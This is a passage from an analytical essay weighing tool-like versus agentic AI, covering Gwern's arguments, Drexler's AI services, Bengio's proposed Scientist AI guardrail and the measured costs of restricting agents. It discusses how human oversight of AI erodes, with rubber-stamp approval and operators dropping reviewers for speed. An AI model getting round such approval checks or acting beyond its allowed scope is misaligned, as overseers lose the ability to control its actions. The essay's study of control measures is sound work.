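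Gwern Branwen made two arguments against him in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). His economic argument is that people want things done, and advice is only a substitute. People who use a map want to arrive, and would happily skip the driving. Having a person approve every decision also slows the system down. If the human takes up half the time a share-trading program needs for each decision, removing the human could double the program's speed, and a rival will be tempted to do that.

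Gwern adds that the human may stop contributing anything. In chess between human-computer teams, the humans at first improved the computers' play by choosing among suggested moves. From around 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The chess example shows less about containment than it seems to. A reviewer who can't improve a chess move might still be able to veto a dangerous experiment, since the two jobs need different knowledge. But someone who approves hundreds of proposals may stop reading them, and Gwern reports signs that military pressure was pushing the people who oversee drones to approve decisions without scrutiny.

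His other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. It will often be better, because it can choose what to study. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish how much better agents will be. Many of the "actions" Gwern lists take place inside the computer. A network can choose which part of its input to examine, how long to think, or which stored examples to learn from, without affecting anything outside. AlphaGo's practice games took place in a simulation. A contained machine could have all these abilities. It would be at a disadvantage mainly when it had to learn from the real world, as a robot does when it practises gripping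 objects, and even then it could propose experiments.

Eric Drexler argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could get very advanced capabilities from many separate AI services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might design a drug, another might predict its side effects and a third might plan its manufacture. No single system would need broad goals of its own. Gwern summarizes the report as claiming that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency, though Gwern predicts the opposite.

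Drexler's model fits the three cases well, since EDEN, the Togo model and AIFS are all services in his sense. However, someone could connect the services and let them run by themselves. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* similarly argues that people who know how to build safe systems from tools could probably use the same methods to build dangerous agents. It also quotes Drexler as saying he takes concerns about agents for granted and doesn't mean to dismiss them. His report therefore supports the idea that people could do without unrestricted machines, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

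In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system, meaning one with no goals to pursue in the world. One part would develop theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would include estimates of uncertainty in their output. The researchers hope the system could speed up research and also act as a guardrail, by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

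A working Scientist AI would be a direct answer to the paper, because it could advise on epidemics or the climate without being free to act. But it is a research proposal, and nobody has built one that matches the best general agents. The guardrail would also depend on a learned model of the world, which would make a proof difficult.

So far, Gwern's prediction about the market looks better than Karnofsky's. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them and it makes business sense. But agents could be profitable without being necessary for solving society's hardest problems.

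### What has anyone measured?

Restrictions could cost operators in capability, speed or competitive position, and the evidence on each is very different.

In theory, these restrictions could make a machine less capable. Any sound set of rules for approving programs rejects some safe ones, and a language whose programs always stop may need far longer programs to do the same task. The theory doesn't show whether the lost programs would have helped anyone. Nobody seems to have compared how one AI system does on the same practical problem with and without these restrictions.

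The closest figures come from protein design. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, AI agents tried to design binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target and can be a starting point for drugs. With very little human help, more than 20% of their designs worked across 15 targets, though the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports a 40% rate on one target, compared with 3.7% for human entrants in an earlier competition. Anthropic reported these results itself, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out, but two outside laboratories did the testing.

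This is some evidence that capable agents are worth having. It doesn't measure how much restrictions would reduce their usefulness, because it compares the agents with people, not with restricted versions of the same agents. People also supplied the targets and tested the designs, so the agents didn't need freedom to act in the laboratory to get these results. Anthropic expects that guidance from expert protein designers would improve the results further, which suggests that human involvement isn't always a hindrance.

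Speed is easier to measure, because operators can time a verifier or reviewer and compare that with the time the rest of the work takes. Cai and colleagues did this for Keel, whose checks take a tiny fraction of a second. Comparable figures for human approval of AI-designed experiments would be very useful, but none of the three cases includes them.

The competitive disadvantage is the most uncertain drawback, and it may matter most. Gwern gives examples from trading, chess and warfare but doesn't estimate how much business a cautious developer would lose. The loss probably varies a lot. A trading firm that waits a second for approval may lose every trade, while a weather service loses little by letting a forecaster read the forecast before it issues a warning.

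Researchers could measure how much capability and speed an agent loses under restrictions by making a side-by-side comparison, as ECMWF does when it runs two models. They could give the same agent the same research problem twice, once with direct control of a robotic laboratory that contained nothing dangerous and once with a person approving each experiment, and compare what it found and how long it took.
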